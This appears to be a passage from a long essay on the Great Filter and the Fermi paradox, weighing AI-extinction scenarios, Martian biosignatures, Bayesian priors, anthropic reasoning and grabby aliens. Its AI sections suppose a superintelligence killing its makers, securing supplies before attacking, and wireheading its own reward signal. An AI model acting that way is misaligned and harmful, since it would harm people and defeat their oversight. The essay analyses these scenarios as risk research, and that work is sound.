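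The dilemma has gaps, so an early filter isn't the only possibility left. Readers of Armstrong's argument soon pointed out that civilizations might die shortly before they build AI. If only one civilization in a million survives this dangerous period, the risk of extinction has to average about 24% a year over 50 years, or 2.7% a year over 500. The usual reply is that different species will discover technologies in different orders, so the fatal one won't always come before AI.

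Garrett's first extinction scenario avoids that reply. Weaker AI comes before superintelligence almost by definition, so a war run by weaker AI would fall in the right period on every planet. Of the AI proposals, this one fits the silence best, because it leaves no machine capable of expanding. But it requires nearly every civilization to give machines control of its deadliest weapons and then fight a war that leaves no survivors. A species with a single government, or one that never built enough weapons to kill everyone, would escape this fate.

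A second gap concerns what we would see. If AI spreads at almost the speed of light, it arrives soon after the first light from its expansion. An expansion that starts at a distance *d* (in light-years) and travels at a fraction *β* of the speed of light gives a warning, in years, of

$$d\left(\frac{1}{\beta}-1\right)$$

If machines expanded toward us from the far side of our Galaxy, 100,000 light-years away, at 99.9% of light speed, we would have about 100 years' warning. At 90%, we would have about 11,000 years. Commenters on Lewis's 2012 post argued that we should therefore expect to see nothing until it is too late. Machines from a galaxy 100 million light-years away would have to travel at 99.9999% of light speed to leave us only a century's warning. The commenters never settled how a probe moving that fast would survive collisions with interstellar matter or slow down when it arrived.

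Very fast expansion would explain why we see no approaching machines, but not why none have already arrived, since they could have set out at any time over billions of years. To explain that, we also have to consider that nobody would be here to ask if the machines had arrived. *AI x risk is a possible solution to the Fermi paradox* (2023) considers a more extreme version in which AI travels faster than light, so no civilization could ever see it coming. Physics gives us no reason to think this is possible. In either version, AI isn't a filter, because it expands. The sky would look empty because we happened to be somewhere the machines had not yet reached.

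Armstrong's premise that AI could "easily" colonize the universe is also open to question. A machine may be far more intelligent than any human and still depend on mines, power stations and chip factories that people operate. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Sergey Ivliev proposes a later threshold called autonomous AI-cosmoindustry. A civilization reaches it when its machines can work away from the home planet with little help from living beings, extracting materials, manufacturing, repairing themselves and launching interstellar probes. He guesses that we are 50 to 200 years from it. If the filter comes before that threshold, AI could be easy to build and a civilization would still have some time in which to fail.

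### Machines that die or stay at home

One participant in the discussion of Bostrom's book replied to Amodei that an AI could destroy its civilization in many ways without then spreading across the universe. This is true, and the Great Filter argument can't rule out any of those ways as a danger to us. But AI can explain the absence of advanced civilizations only if it almost never spreads beyond its home.

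An AI might destroy itself along with its makers, as in Garrett's nuclear war. It might also design a lethal virus but be unable to keep the power on once everyone was dead. In either case, the AI would have to be dangerous enough to end a civilization but not capable enough to survive the result. Some AIs may well fall into that range. But an AI that plans ahead has a strong reason to secure its supplies before attacking, and such accidents become less likely as AIs become more intelligent. If there were 50 million civilizations, self-destruction could explain the silence only if no more than about one in 70 million were exceptions.

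An AI might also have goals that require few resources. The standard example is wireheading, in which a machine takes control of its own reward signal and loses interest in the rest of the world. This is a better candidate for a universal failure than any explanation based on alien politics, because it could follow from the way learning machines work, regardless of their builders' culture. But nobody has shown that every method of training a superintelligence eventually produces a machine that tampers with its own rewards. Even a wireheaded machine might have a use for resources elsewhere, to protect its reward signal against asteroids, rivals and the eventual death of its star.

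The orthogonality thesis is also a problem for this explanation. If intelligence can go with any goal, some AIs will have modest goals and others will have goals that no amount of matter can satisfy. A civilization may also build more than one AI. Suppose that 99% of AIs are content to stay at home and that each civilization builds ten, whose goals are independent. About 10% of civilizations would then produce at least one AI that wants to expand, which is far too many to explain the absence of advanced civilizations if civilizations are common. A stay-at-home AI could prevent this by stopping its civilization from building any others, but then the first AI would need to have modest goals in almost every civilization.

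In May 2026, the astrophysicist Sergey Popov offered an explanation that doesn't require anyone to die. As Ivliev describes it, civilizations become too complex for their members to govern, so they delegate their most important decisions to AI. The AI is rational and sees that the reasons for spreading across the Galaxy are mostly prestige and romance, so it advises against going or doesn't go.

Hanson's world government has to enforce its ban on expansion for millions of years. It is hard to imagine any human institution doing that, but a machine that copied its own goals faithfully might. It is much less clear why every machine would choose not to expand. Rationality helps an agent achieve its goals but doesn't determine what those goals are. An AI that values knowledge, or the survival of its makers, has reasons other than prestige to leave its home system.

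Ivliev makes this reply with a simple comparison. Let *p* be the chance per billion years that a disaster destroys a civilization confined to one place, *V* the value that the civilization puts on its own survival, and *c* the cost of sending backups elsewhere. Sending them is rational if

$$pV>c$$

The inequality assumes that the backups work every time and that *V* and *c* are in the same units, but neither simplification matters much if *c* is tiny. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of light speed has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, about as much as the sunlight falling on a square kilometre near Earth in nine hours. Ivliev counts about 10,000 target systems within 100 light-years. Sending one probe to each would take about 0.4% of the electricity the world now generates in a year, not counting engine losses or braking on arrival. An AI would decide this was not worth the energy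 only if it put almost no value on surviving or was almost certain that nothing could ever go wrong at home.

Dougan expects civilizations to die out for lack of children. He assumes that their machines don't spread into space because they remain tools and stop when their makers are gone. He then proposes that machines in general will not become conscious, since otherwise we would see them colonizing the universe.

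The inference fails because we would also see no machines if nobody had ever built any. A tool can keep working after its owner is gone if someone has told it to, and at least some members of a dwindling civilization would probably want to leave something behind. Dougan's explanation requires that almost no dying civilization has anyone who gives that instruction.

### Machines that spread quietly

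Ivliev expects machines to spread, but in ways that are hard to see. In his scenario, a civilization launches about one probe a year for 10,000 years. Each probe that arrives builds two or three more from local material, and within a few million years there are between a million and a billion of them. They are small, spend most of their time dormant and leave living worlds alone. They carry archives, scientific instruments and perhaps genomes or embryos, and they limit their own copying to prevent runaway growth. None of this would produce the waste heat that astronomers look for in other galaxies.

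This could explain why we see no galactic engineering, but Ivliev doesn't use it to explain the whole silence. *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Tomaswick, 2026), a report on his paper, suggests that successful civilizations may be living quietly in galaxies that look empty. Ivliev thinks it more likely that no old civilization with self-sustaining machines ever arose within reach of us, because the probes of such a civilization should be here and we know of none. He places the filter before autonomous space industry and expects any civilization that gets past it to be quiet.

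He puts too much weight on our failure so far to find a probe. If expansion is as quiet and searches for artifacts are as underdeveloped as he says, that failure is weak evidence about whether one is here. He has a stronger case that a careful search of the Moon, the asteroids and stable orbits would test the idea.

Quietness must also be nearly universal to explain the silence. Ivliev rejects the idea that every civilization would refuse to expand, because values differ and a small minority would be enough to settle a large region. The same argument applies to his own proposal. Even if most machine civilizations prefer small probes and low power, a single one that wants more energy could make itself visible, given a few million years. Copying errors are another problem. If a network has made a billion copies and one in a hundred million loses its limit on reproduction, about ten probes will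 be able to multiply without limit, and the others will have to stop every one of them.

### Before or after machine intelligence?

The proposals explain different outcomes, although all of them involve AI.

| Proposal | Does the civilization build advanced machine intelligence? | Why we see no expansion |
|---|---|---|
| AI is hard (Armstrong) | No | It never has the machines that could easily colonize space |
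| War run by weaker AI (Garrett) | No | Makers and machines die together |
| Superintelligence kills its makers (Garrett, Bailey) | Yes | Unexplained, unless the machine also dies or stays at home |
| AI judges expansion pointless (Popov) | Yes | The civilization survives at home |
| Machines remain tools (Dougan) | Capable machines, but none that act for themselves | The makers die out and the machines stop |
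| Quiet expansion (Ivliev) | Hardly ever | The few that succeed spread out of sight |

Civilizations would never produce advanced machine intelligence if it were too hard to build, or if a war run by weaker AI or an unrelated disaster stopped them first. But if Popov is right, the Galaxy could contain a million working machine intelligences, each staying near its own star.

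## Would finding life elsewhere mean that the obstacle lies ahead?

AI can be what stops nearly every civilization only if many civilizations have arisen. Bostrom saw that Mars might provide evidence about this, and hoped it would be sterile. If life began there independently of life on Earth, he argued, it must begin fairly easily, since two origins around one star would suggest millions across the Galaxy. Some later step would then have to explain why we see no advanced civilizations, and we might not have reached that step yet.

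He still wanted scientists to look. Finding a fossil wouldn't harm us, but it might show that our prospects had been poor all along.

### Why a trilobite would be worse than a microbe

If we found microbes on Mars, there would still be many difficult steps between them and us where the obstacle could lie. Bostrom points out that life on Earth took about 1.8 billion years to get from the simplest cells to cells with nuclei. A fossil trilobite would show that life on Mars had got past that step and several others. Bostrom thought finding a vertebrate skeleton would be "by far the worst news ever printed on a newspaper cover", because so few of the steps behind us could then be the obstacle.

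For a rough estimate, suppose that one of Hanson's nine steps contains the whole filter and that each step is equally likely to contain it. Only the ninth is ahead of us, so the chance of a late filter starts at about 11%. If we find life that arose independently elsewhere, we can rule out the steps it has taken, and the remaining steps stay equally likely.

Finding life on Mars can't rule out the first step, the right star system, as the obstacle, because Mars and Earth share a star. We were bound to find ourselves in a suitable system, however rare such systems are. Finding life around another star would rule out that step too.

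| What we find | Chance of a late filter if we find it on Mars | If we find it around another star |
|---|---|---|
| Simple single-celled life | 14% | 17% |
| Complex single-celled life | 17% | 20% |
| Multi-celled life | 25% | 33% |
| Tool-using animals with big brains | 33% | 50% |
| A civilization at our stage | 50% | 100% |

The equal weights are arbitrary, and with them, finding microbes barely raises the chance of a late filter. If we instead assign 80% to the origin of life, 15% to the other past steps and 5% to the future, finding independent microbes on Mars would raise that chance from 5% to 25%. People who attribute the silence mainly to the origin of life, as in Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's calculation, should therefore be the most worried by evidence that life began twice.

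### If Martian life is related to ours

Bostrom's argument requires that life began separately on Mars. Impacts have knocked rocks off the planet, and people have collected hundreds of them on Earth as meteorites. Microbes might have travelled inside such rocks, either from Mars to Earth or from Earth to Mars. Life on both planets would then have a single origin, and we would learn very little from it about how often life begins.

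Let *r* be the chance that life begins on a suitable planet, and *τ* the chance that it spread between Earth and Mars. Given that Earth has life, the chance that Mars has or had it too is

$$\tau+(1-\tau)\,r$$

If *τ* is 10%, we have at least a 10% chance of finding life on Mars even if life almost never begins. Finding life there could then favor an easy origin over a rare one by at most ten to one. If life couldn't travel between the planets, the same discovery might favor an easy origin by billions to one.

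Even if life on Mars and Earth descended from the same microbes, a Martian trilobite would be no less worrying as evidence about the later steps in evolution, because those microbes would have evolved into animals twice.

### Verendel and Häggström's test

Verendel and Häggström tested whether finding life should lower our estimate of *q*, the chance that a civilization at our stage goes on to expand visibly. They split the early filter into two parts:

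$$p=rs$$

Here *r* is the chance that a suitable planet develops life to about the level of an amoeba, and *s* is the chance that such life goes on to reach our stage. With *rs* in place of *p*, the chance that all *N* sites fail becomes

$$P(\text{silence}\mid r,s,q)=(1-rsq)^N$$

Finding primitive life on one planet multiplies this expression by *r*, and finding a civilization at our stage multiplies it by *rs*. Finding extinct primitive life multiplies it by *r*(1 − *s*), which is close to *r* if *s* is small, so an ancient fossil affects the result nearly as much as a living microbe. They follow Bostrom in leaving out our own existence as evidence about *p*, but acknowledge that this choice is disputed.

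They try three priors. The first is uniform and treats *r*, *s* and *q* as independent. They think this gives too little weight to very small values, such as an *r* below 10⁻⁵⁰. The second is log-uniform down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and keeps the three chances independent. The third is also log-uniform but assumes that *r*, *s* and *q* are all equal.

They compare the priors by the expected value of *q*, its average over all the possibilities weighted by how credible they are. With *N* at 10²², the model gives these values:

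| Prior | Expected *q* after the silence | After also finding primitive life | After finding a civilization at our stage instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, independent | 3.8% | 2.0% | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Log-uniform, independent | 0.42% | 0.35% | 7 × 10⁻²² |
| Log-uniform, all three equal | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ |

With either independent prior, finding life lowers expected *q*, as Bostrom and Hanson argued. The silence implies that the product *rsq* is tiny, so if *r* turns out to be large, *s* or *q* must be smaller than we thought.

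Finding primitive life would be fairly mild bad news, though. It would halve expected *q* with the uniform prior and lower it by less than a fifth with the log-uniform one, because *s* can still be tiny. Finding a civilization at our stage would mean that *r* and *s* are probably both large, and *q* would then have to account for nearly all of the silence.

### When a discovery would be good news

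With the third prior, finding primitive life raises expected *q* about 120-fold, and finding a civilization raises it further. Suppose, by analogy, we know that hardly anyone passes all three exams in a course, and then learn that one student passed the first. If different teachers set the exams, the difficulty probably lies in the other two. But if one teacher sets all three at the same level, a pass in the first suggests that the others are also a little easier than we thought.

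Verendel and Häggström suggest that universes may resemble cellular automata, grids of cells that follow simple rules and often produce either rich patterns or almost nothing. Life, intelligence and lasting civilizations may then all be fairly likely or all be very unlikely, depending on whether our universe is generally friendly or hostile to complexity. Finding life elsewhere would suggest that the universe is friendlier than we thought, and therefore that every step toward a lasting civilization is more likely.

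Finding life elsewhere would not be very good news, because even after the 120-fold rise, expected *q* is only about one in 43 million. If all three chances are equal, the silence means that each is probably below about one in 20 million. Life on any particular planet would then be so unlikely that finding it on Mars would be a good reason to doubt the prior.

Verendel and Häggström accept that this prior is dogmatic, since it rules out every case in which the three chances differ. In an appendix, they allow every combination of *r*, *s* and *q* by mixing it with the independent uniform prior, which gets a weight of *ε*. They prove that as *ε* approaches zero, expected *q* approaches its value under the correlated prior alone, both before and after the discovery. So if *ε* is small enough, finding life still raises expected *q*.

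They don't say how small *ε* has to be, but with *N* at 10²² it could be one half. The uniform prior makes the silence so improbable that observing it almost eliminates that part of the mixture, so this is a rather easy test.

Mixing in the independent log-uniform prior is a harder test, because that prior is compatible with the silence. Finding primitive life then raises expected *q* if the correlated prior starts with more than about 19% of the probability. If the two priors start out equally probable, expected *q* rises from 0.22% to 0.35%. It rises because the discovery practically rules out the correlated prior, which made our prospects look hopeless.

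Verendel and Häggström still find some appeal in the argument that life elsewhere would be bad news, and they consider the perfectly correlated prior too extreme to be a very good choice. They also warn that we have no solid independent evidence for any of these priors, and that we have so little data that the choice of prior matters.

Some correlation between *r* and *s* seems plausible, because both depend on how readily chemistry and evolution produce complex things. There is less reason to expect either to correlate strongly with *q*, which depends on weapons, institutions and the difficulty of space travel. Any correlation with *q* could even be negative, because if living things are easy to assemble, deadly viruses may be too.

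A correlation between steps is also different from a correlation between civilizations. In Verendel and Häggström's model, the planets never affect one another, whichever prior we choose. Their third prior only means that if we learn how hard one step is, we also learn how hard the others are. Hostile probes would link the fates of separate civilizations, but an easy origin of life would not be evidence that such probes exist. If the universe were hostile to complexity, there would be few failed civilizations to explain, just as there would be if the origin of life were very improbable.

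### What has anyone found on Mars?

Nobody has confirmed life on Mars. The best candidate evidence so far comes from Cheyava Falls, a rock that NASA's Perseverance rover examined in 2024 in an ancient river valley at the edge of Jezero crater. *Redox-driven mineral and organic associations in Jezero Crater, Mars* (Hurowitz, Tice and colleagues, 2025) describes mudstone that contains organic carbon, dark specks 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres across, and larger "leopard spots" with dark rims and pale centres.

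The specks and rims contain an iron phosphate, probably vivianite, and the centres contain an iron sulfide, probably greigite. Neither the specks nor the spots lie in layers, so they probably formed after the mud had settled. Where the rover's instruments detected more organic matter, they also found more of these minerals and less of the oxidized iron that makes Martian rock red. The organic matter therefore seems to have reacted with iron and sulfate in the mud.

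Microbes on Earth get energy from such reactions and leave the same minerals behind, but the reactions could also have happened without life. Many organic compounds can convert the iron at temperatures between 10 and 80°C. The sulfide is harder to explain without life. Unless microbes are involved, organic matter converts sulfate to sulfide extremely slowly below about 150 to 200°C, and the rock shows no clear sign of having been that hot. Volcanic gas could have supplied the sulfide, but the rover had found no evidence of a source.

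Hurowitz and colleagues call the find a "potential biosignature", meaning that it is consistent with life but more data are needed to decide whether life produced it. Geologists still disagree about whether life produced similar spots in rocks on Earth.

The evidence for ancient life on Mars grew in 2026 but remained inconclusive. *Did NASA just find evidence of ancient life on Mars?* (Gohd, 2026) reports hundreds of organic detections in two mudstones, the most robust found in the crater. *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock* (Inyama, 2026) notes that the molecules could come from life or from ordinary chemistry, and that only samples brought to Earth can show which. By November, the rover was examining silica-rich rocks just outside the crater, according to a NASA update published as *Mars Perseverance Update* (Cowing, 2026). Silica preserves microscopic fossils very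 well, but the update reports none.

Perseverance has drilled a core from Cheyava Falls, but NASA has no funded plan to collect it. Semafor's *NASA won’t bring back Mars sample* (2026) reports that the cancelled return mission was expected to cost $11 billion and finish around 2040. Congress instead provided $110 million for related technology, which a group of senators considers too little, according to SpaceNews' *Senators seek increased funding for NASA Mars missions*. Payload's *House Minibus Bill Would Kill Mars Sample Return* mentions that China is planning its own sample return mission, Tianwen-3, but that mission would bring back different rocks.

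If the spots turn out to have a non-biological origin, expected *q* will barely change. Even proof that Mars had always been sterile would raise it only from 3.8% to 3.9% with the independent uniform prior, and by less than a thousandth of its value with the log-uniform one. Someone who thinks life may be extremely rare already expects Mars to be lifeless. The lifeless Mars that Bostrom hopes for would therefore be much less comforting than he suggests.

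If the spots do come from life, we would still need to know whether that life was related to ours. We probably can't tell from the minerals, since unrelated microbes could have evolved to use iron and sulfate because both were available. A shared genetic code would be much better evidence of common ancestry, but DNA would not survive in rocks more than three billion years old. Scientists could therefore bring the core back to Earth, prove that Mars once had life, and still not know whether Bostrom's argument applies.

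Finding life that clearly arose independently of ours would make it more likely that many civilizations have reached our stage. It would also strengthen the case for a late filter, unless we had good reason to think that the steps are correlated. But we would learn little about how often microbes evolve into anything that can build a radio.

### Looking for life and technology around other stars

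Telescopes can look for gases and other signs of life on planets too far away to have exchanged microbes with Earth by meteorite. Haqq-Misra and colleagues used the rule of three to calculate that if astronomers find no life on about 60 habitable planets, they can conclude that fewer than 5% of such planets have it. The largest version of LUVOIR, a space telescope that NASA was then considering, could have examined about that many.

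They then consider a second search, for technology on planets with life, and interpret the four possible combinations of results.

| Life | Technology on planets with life | What Haqq-Misra and colleagues conclude | Planets needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Common | There is no filter, or it is behind us | About 50 |
| Common | Absent | The filter is in our recent past or near future | About 100 |
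| Rare | Common | The filter is at the origin of life, or one civilization has spread widely | About 300 |
| Rare | Absent | We may be alone or among the first, and a filter could still be ahead | About 3,000 |

The first conclusion doesn't follow. Finding many planets with lasting technology would be excellent news, because it would show that civilizations can survive problems like ours. But *p* would then be large, and since we still see no settlers, *q* would have to be tiny. The filter would be ahead of us, though perhaps it would be harmless, with civilizations living for a very long time but never leaving home. Haqq-Misra and colleagues suggest that if life is rare but technology is common, interstellar travel may be impossible.

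Finding life but no technology wouldn't tell us whether the filter is early or late. Intelligence may rarely evolve. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) notes that Earth took about four billion years to produce a technological species, which might mean that such species are rare even if life is common. Or civilizations may arise on every living planet and die quickly. If each living planet had one civilization that lasted a thousand years during four billion years of life, only about one planet in four million would have one at any given time. In either case, astronomers who examined a hundred living planets would almost certainly find no technology.

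Finding no life at all would also be a problem. Haqq-Misra and colleagues calculate that if 60 planets show neither life nor technology, at most 64% of living planets have detectable technology. This assumes that 5% of the planets, or three of the 60, have life, but 5% is only the upper limit. The sample may contain no living planets, in which case we can't learn from it how often life produces technology.

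Comparing simple biospheres with more developed ones would be more useful. Haqq-Misra and colleagues distinguish planets where life has little effect on its surroundings, as on the early Earth, from planets where life has transformed them, as it later did on Earth by adding oxygen to the air. If the first kind is common and the second very rare, a large part of the filter probably lies between them, at a stage we have already passed. Astronomers could discover this without finding any civilizations, living or extinct.

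## Does the fact that we exist change the odds?

Earth is the one planet where we know that life began and a civilization followed, but we can't treat it as a random sample. Anyone who asks about the odds lives on a planet that produced a civilization, whether half of all planets do or only one in 10²⁰. This is an observation selection effect, like the one that affects the evidence from life's early start. If we had instead picked Earth at random from a list of habitable planets and then found people on it, we could count it as one success in one trial. Starting from a uniform prior on *p*, the chance that a site reaches our stage, we would then estimate *p* at two thirds.

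Our existence is still evidence against values of *p* so small that the whole universe would probably be empty. Philosophers disagree about whether we can learn more from it, particularly whether we should expect many civilizations like ours rather than a few.

### Two rules for reasoning from existence

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were chosen at random from the observers who actually exist in your reference class. Your reference class is the group you count yourself among, such as all humans who ever live. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you give more weight to hypotheses that imply more observers in your situation.

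Xu's *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* illustrates SIA with an example from the philosophers John Leslie and Nick Bostrom. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms and later learn that its number is ten or lower.

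| Rule | Chance of tails when you wake up | Chance of tails after you learn the room number |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 50% | 1% |
| SIA | 99% | 50% |

Under SSA, waking up is not evidence about the coin, because there would be people either way. Your low room number is strong evidence for heads, since it was certain after heads and had only a 1% chance after tails. Under SIA, waking up is strong evidence for tails, because tails creates a hundred times as many people you could be. Learning your room number then cancels that evidence exactly.

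If we replace room numbers with order of birth, the SSA row becomes the doomsday argument. If trillions more humans were still to come, we would be unusually early, so there probably won't be trillions more. Hanson rejected this argument in 1998 and preferred SIA, which blocks it. Katja Grace later found a different doomsday argument that relies on SIA.

### Grace's argument

*SIA doomsday* (Grace, 2010) compares three possible worlds with three planets each. The filter comes before life in the first world, before intelligence in the second, and before space colonization in the third. As Hanson explained in *Very Bad News* (2010), one planet reaches our stage in each of the first two worlds, but all three do in the third, so three of the five civilizations we could belong to are in the world with the late filter. If the worlds started out equally probable, SIA raises the chance of a late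 filter from one third to three fifths.

With more realistic numbers of planets, the shift is enormous. Suppose we think there is only a 1% chance that the filter is late, but a late filter would mean a million civilizations like ours and an early one would mean just one. After applying SIA, the probability of a late filter is

$$\frac{0.01\times10^6}{0.01\times10^6+0.99\times1}\approx 0.9999$$

SIA alone gives us a reason to think that *p* is large, but no reason to think that *q*, the chance of expanding from our stage, is small. But if the silence means that *pq* must be tiny, and *p* is large, then *q* must be tiny.

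Grace claimed that we should end up fairly confident in a large late filter even if we initially gave only a one-in-a-billion chance to half of the filter lying ahead. We can check this with a filter of 22 powers of ten. If half of it lies ahead, *p* is 10⁻¹¹. If at most one power of ten lies ahead, *p* is no more than 10⁻²¹. There are therefore at least ten billion times as many civilizations at our stage if half the filter lies ahead. Multiplying by that ratio turns odds of a billion to one against the late filter into odds of at least ten to one in its favor.

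Xu gives a version without separate early and late scenarios. Suppose *pq* is 10⁻¹⁰ and *p* is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1. Then *p* has a 10% chance of being above 0.1. SIA raises this to 90%, so there is also a 90% chance that *q* is below one in a billion.

Hanson accepted Grace's argument and wrote that he was now far more eager to improve refuges. In a later post, *Beware future filters*, he warned that if even a tenth of the filter, measured in powers of ten, lies ahead of us, we have less than a 1% chance of starting a visible wave of colonization.

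### A run of failures to explain

The case for a shared cause of failure needed independent evidence that *K*, the number of civilizations that have reached our stage, is large, and SIA would provide it. In the earlier illustration, which gave even odds to one civilization and to a thousand, the silence left us almost certain that we were alone, but SIA reverses that conclusion.

| Hypothesis | After the silence | After also applying SIA |
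|---|---|---|
| We are alone | 99% | 9% |
| 1,000 civilizations and a shared cause | 1% | 91% |
| 1,000 civilizations with separate fates | 0.004% | 0.4% |

This is the strongest support that our existence gives a common explanation, but it is limited. SIA makes it more likely that there are many failures to explain. It doesn't favor a shared cause over separate fates, because it multiplies the weight of both thousand-civilization hypotheses by a thousand. The shared cause is more probable here only because we assumed that separate civilizations would succeed 1% of the time. With the log-uniform prior on their success rate instead, separate fates have a probability of about 98% and the shared cause 2%.

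### Attempts to block the argument

Stuart Armstrong first endorsed Grace's argument and then objected that it leaves out time. SIA favors hypotheses on which many civilizations are at our stage now. To infer a late filter, we also need many civilizations to have reached our stage long enough ago to have had time to expand. If life everywhere in the galaxy took billions of years to develop and nothing ever stopped it, there could be a million civilizations today, all too young to have reached us. SIA would also favor that hypothesis, even though it involves no filter.

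This is a real gap, but the timing would have to be remarkable. If there are a million civilizations and none has had the two million years that probes need to cross the Galaxy, all of them must have reached our stage within the last 0.04% of the past five billion years. Annis's gamma-ray bursts would delay intelligence in many places at once, but would not synchronize it nearly so precisely. Armstrong himself still suspected that SIA would slightly raise the chance of doom. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* later modelled when civilizations arise and how far they spread, and found that SIA still lowers the estimated share of civilizations that expand.

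Armstrong also constructed an example in which SIA raised the chance of an early filter from 10% to 12%. Grace replied that such examples compare large worlds that have an early filter with small worlds that have a late one. Among worlds of the same size, SIA makes a late filter more likely.

Another critic argued in *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* that aliens are irrelevant because none of them could have our exact experiences. Only one planet in the observable universe fits what we know about Earth's mass, distance from the Sun and history, so there is only one place we could be, however many other civilizations exist.

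The critic withdrew this objection after a discussion with readers. Suppose an early filter lets life arise on just one of four planets, while a late filter lets it arise on all four. If life on Earth would always lead to you, the probability that you exist is 1/4 with the early filter and 1 with the late filter. The critic had mistakenly assumed that you exist on Earth under both hypotheses before comparing them.

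A better version of the objection applies to a very large universe. The statistician Radford Neal's rule, full non-indexical conditioning, favors a world in proportion to the chance that anyone in it has exactly your experiences. Grace's *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future* explains that this usually gives results close to SIA's. But if the universe is so large that some copy of Earth would exist even with a severe early filter, that chance is nearly one whether the filter is early or late, and the shift disappears. Under SIA the shift remains, because SIA counts the copies.

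### Simulated observers

Drawing on interviews with Carl Shulman, Xu accepts SIA but objects that most observers like us could be in simulations. A civilization that expanded across many galaxies could run computer simulations of people who believe they live on a young planet and see no sign of other civilizations. Xu supposes that such simulations would contain a trillion times as many observers in our apparent situation as a galaxy full of civilizations that die at our stage. SIA would then favor expansion with simulations over extinction at our stage by a trillion to one.

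Doubts about whether anyone would run such simulations, or whether the simulated people would be conscious, make little difference. Even if we started out thinking this scenario was a million times less probable than the late filter, SIA would make it a million times more probable. Grace's argument also relies on SIA to overwhelm a low prior, so someone who accepts SIA there can't easily reject it here.

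To produce as many simulated people as possible, expanding civilizations need to use nearly all the matter within reach, and one civilization per reachable region would be enough to do that. Once there are that many, it matters little how common civilizations like ours are outside the simulations, so SIA no longer gives a strong reason to think that *K* is large or the filter late. Xu doesn't endorse SIA, and the result is hardly reassuring, since it replaces the conclusion that we will fail with the conclusion that we are probably simulated. But it undercuts Grace's argument for anyone who thinks simulated observers are possible.

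### Is a late filter bad news?

Wei Dai argued in *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* (2010) that a late filter is better than an early one, so learning that the filter is late shouldn't count as bad news. In Dai's thought experiment, a perfect predictor hid a doomsday device in the solar system a million years ago and then tossed a coin. If the coin landed tails, nothing would happen. If it landed heads, the device would destroy Earth at once if the predictor expected you to leave a certain button alone, or right after you pressed the button if the predictor expected you to press it. Dai argued that you should press it, because being the kind of person who does so gives humanity a million years that it might otherwise have lost.

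Hanson agreed that late filters are better if we consider the universe as a whole, but said that because we already know we passed the early steps, learning that the largest filters lie ahead is still discouraging. Dai then admitted to not really knowing why we call anything good or bad news. They disagreed less about what to do. Dai accepted that devoting resources to stopping late filters could make sense, because copies of us are more common in universes that have them.

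### Doubts about SIA itself

Many people reject SIA because of Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher. In the story, physicists have narrowed the theories of everything down to two, which they consider equally plausible. One implies a trillion times as many observers as the other, and a simple experiment could decide between them. A philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because SIA already favors the theory with more observers by a trillion to one.

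Xu quotes a similar example about space travel from Jay Olson and Toby Ord. After hearing two equally convincing lectures, you think it equally likely that civilizations can expand at a tenth or at nine tenths of the speed of light. Slow expansion leaves room for about a thousand times as many civilizations to reach our stage, so under SIA you become 99.9% sure that travel is slow, without any new evidence about engines.

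Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, goes further and rejects special rules for observers. He argues that the same inference applies to any objects that someone might have selected in an unknown way, so ordinary probability theory should cover it. These arguments don't prove that SIA is false. Its defenders can accept the philosopher's conclusion, but they then have to trust the rule over engineers and physicists in every similar case.

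### Does SSA lead to the same place?

In her honours thesis, Grace argued that we don't need to settle the dispute, because SIA, SSA and Neal's rule all make large future filters more likely than we would otherwise think. With SSA, this depends on the reference class.

Suppose again that a late filter with a million civilizations has a 1% prior, and that with an early filter, the one civilization has 100 billion members at our stage and 10²⁰ descendants. If the reference class includes the descendants, only one observer in a billion is at our stage in the early-filter world, while all of them are in the late-filter world. SSA then favors the late filter by about ten million to one. If the class includes only people at our stage, everyone in it is in our position in both worlds, so the probability of a late filter stays at 1%. If the class also includes simpler creatures on other planets,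 SSA makes the steps between them and us look easier.

In the abstract of the thesis *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), Grace acknowledges that SSA gives different results with some parameters, while the other two rules reliably raise the risk. The agreement is therefore weaker than it sounds. Someone who uses SSA and counts only civilizations at our stage has no reason to accept Grace's conclusion.

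### Grabby aliens

Selection effects could also explain the empty sky. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) describe "grabby" civilizations, which expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control, last until others displace them, and prevent new civilizations like ours from arising there. A civilization that arises independently must therefore start in a region that no grabby civilization has reached yet.

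If grabby civilizations expand at nearly the speed of light, observers like us will usually see an empty sky, because almost any civilization they could have seen would already have reached their planet and prevented them from existing.

Hanson and colleagues built this model to explain why humans appeared so early. If evolution requires several hard steps, most civilizations should arise on planets around long-lived stars. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some living two thousand times as long, so the typical civilization should arise far in the future. Even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years, six hard steps would put us in roughly the first tenth of civilizations to arise. If planets could stay habitable for over a trillion years, we would usually be in the first 1%. These figures assume that the universe stays empty enough for new civilizations to keep arising.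 In the model, grabby civilizations eventually fill it and prevent this, and we are not early among the civilizations that arise before then.

In the model, the chance that a grabby civilization has started in a small region by time *t* is (*t*/*k*)ⁿ, unless another has already taken the region. The power *n* reflects the number of hard steps. The model's other two parameters are *k* and the speed of expansion *s*.

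| Parameter | How Hanson and colleagues estimate it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *n*, how steeply the chance rises with time | From the timing of events in Earth's history | 3 to 12, with 6 as the middle value |
| *k*, which sets how common they are | By treating today as a typical date for one to start | Birth rate known to within about a factor of two |
| *s*, how fast they expand | From the absence of visible alien regions in our sky | More than half the speed of light |

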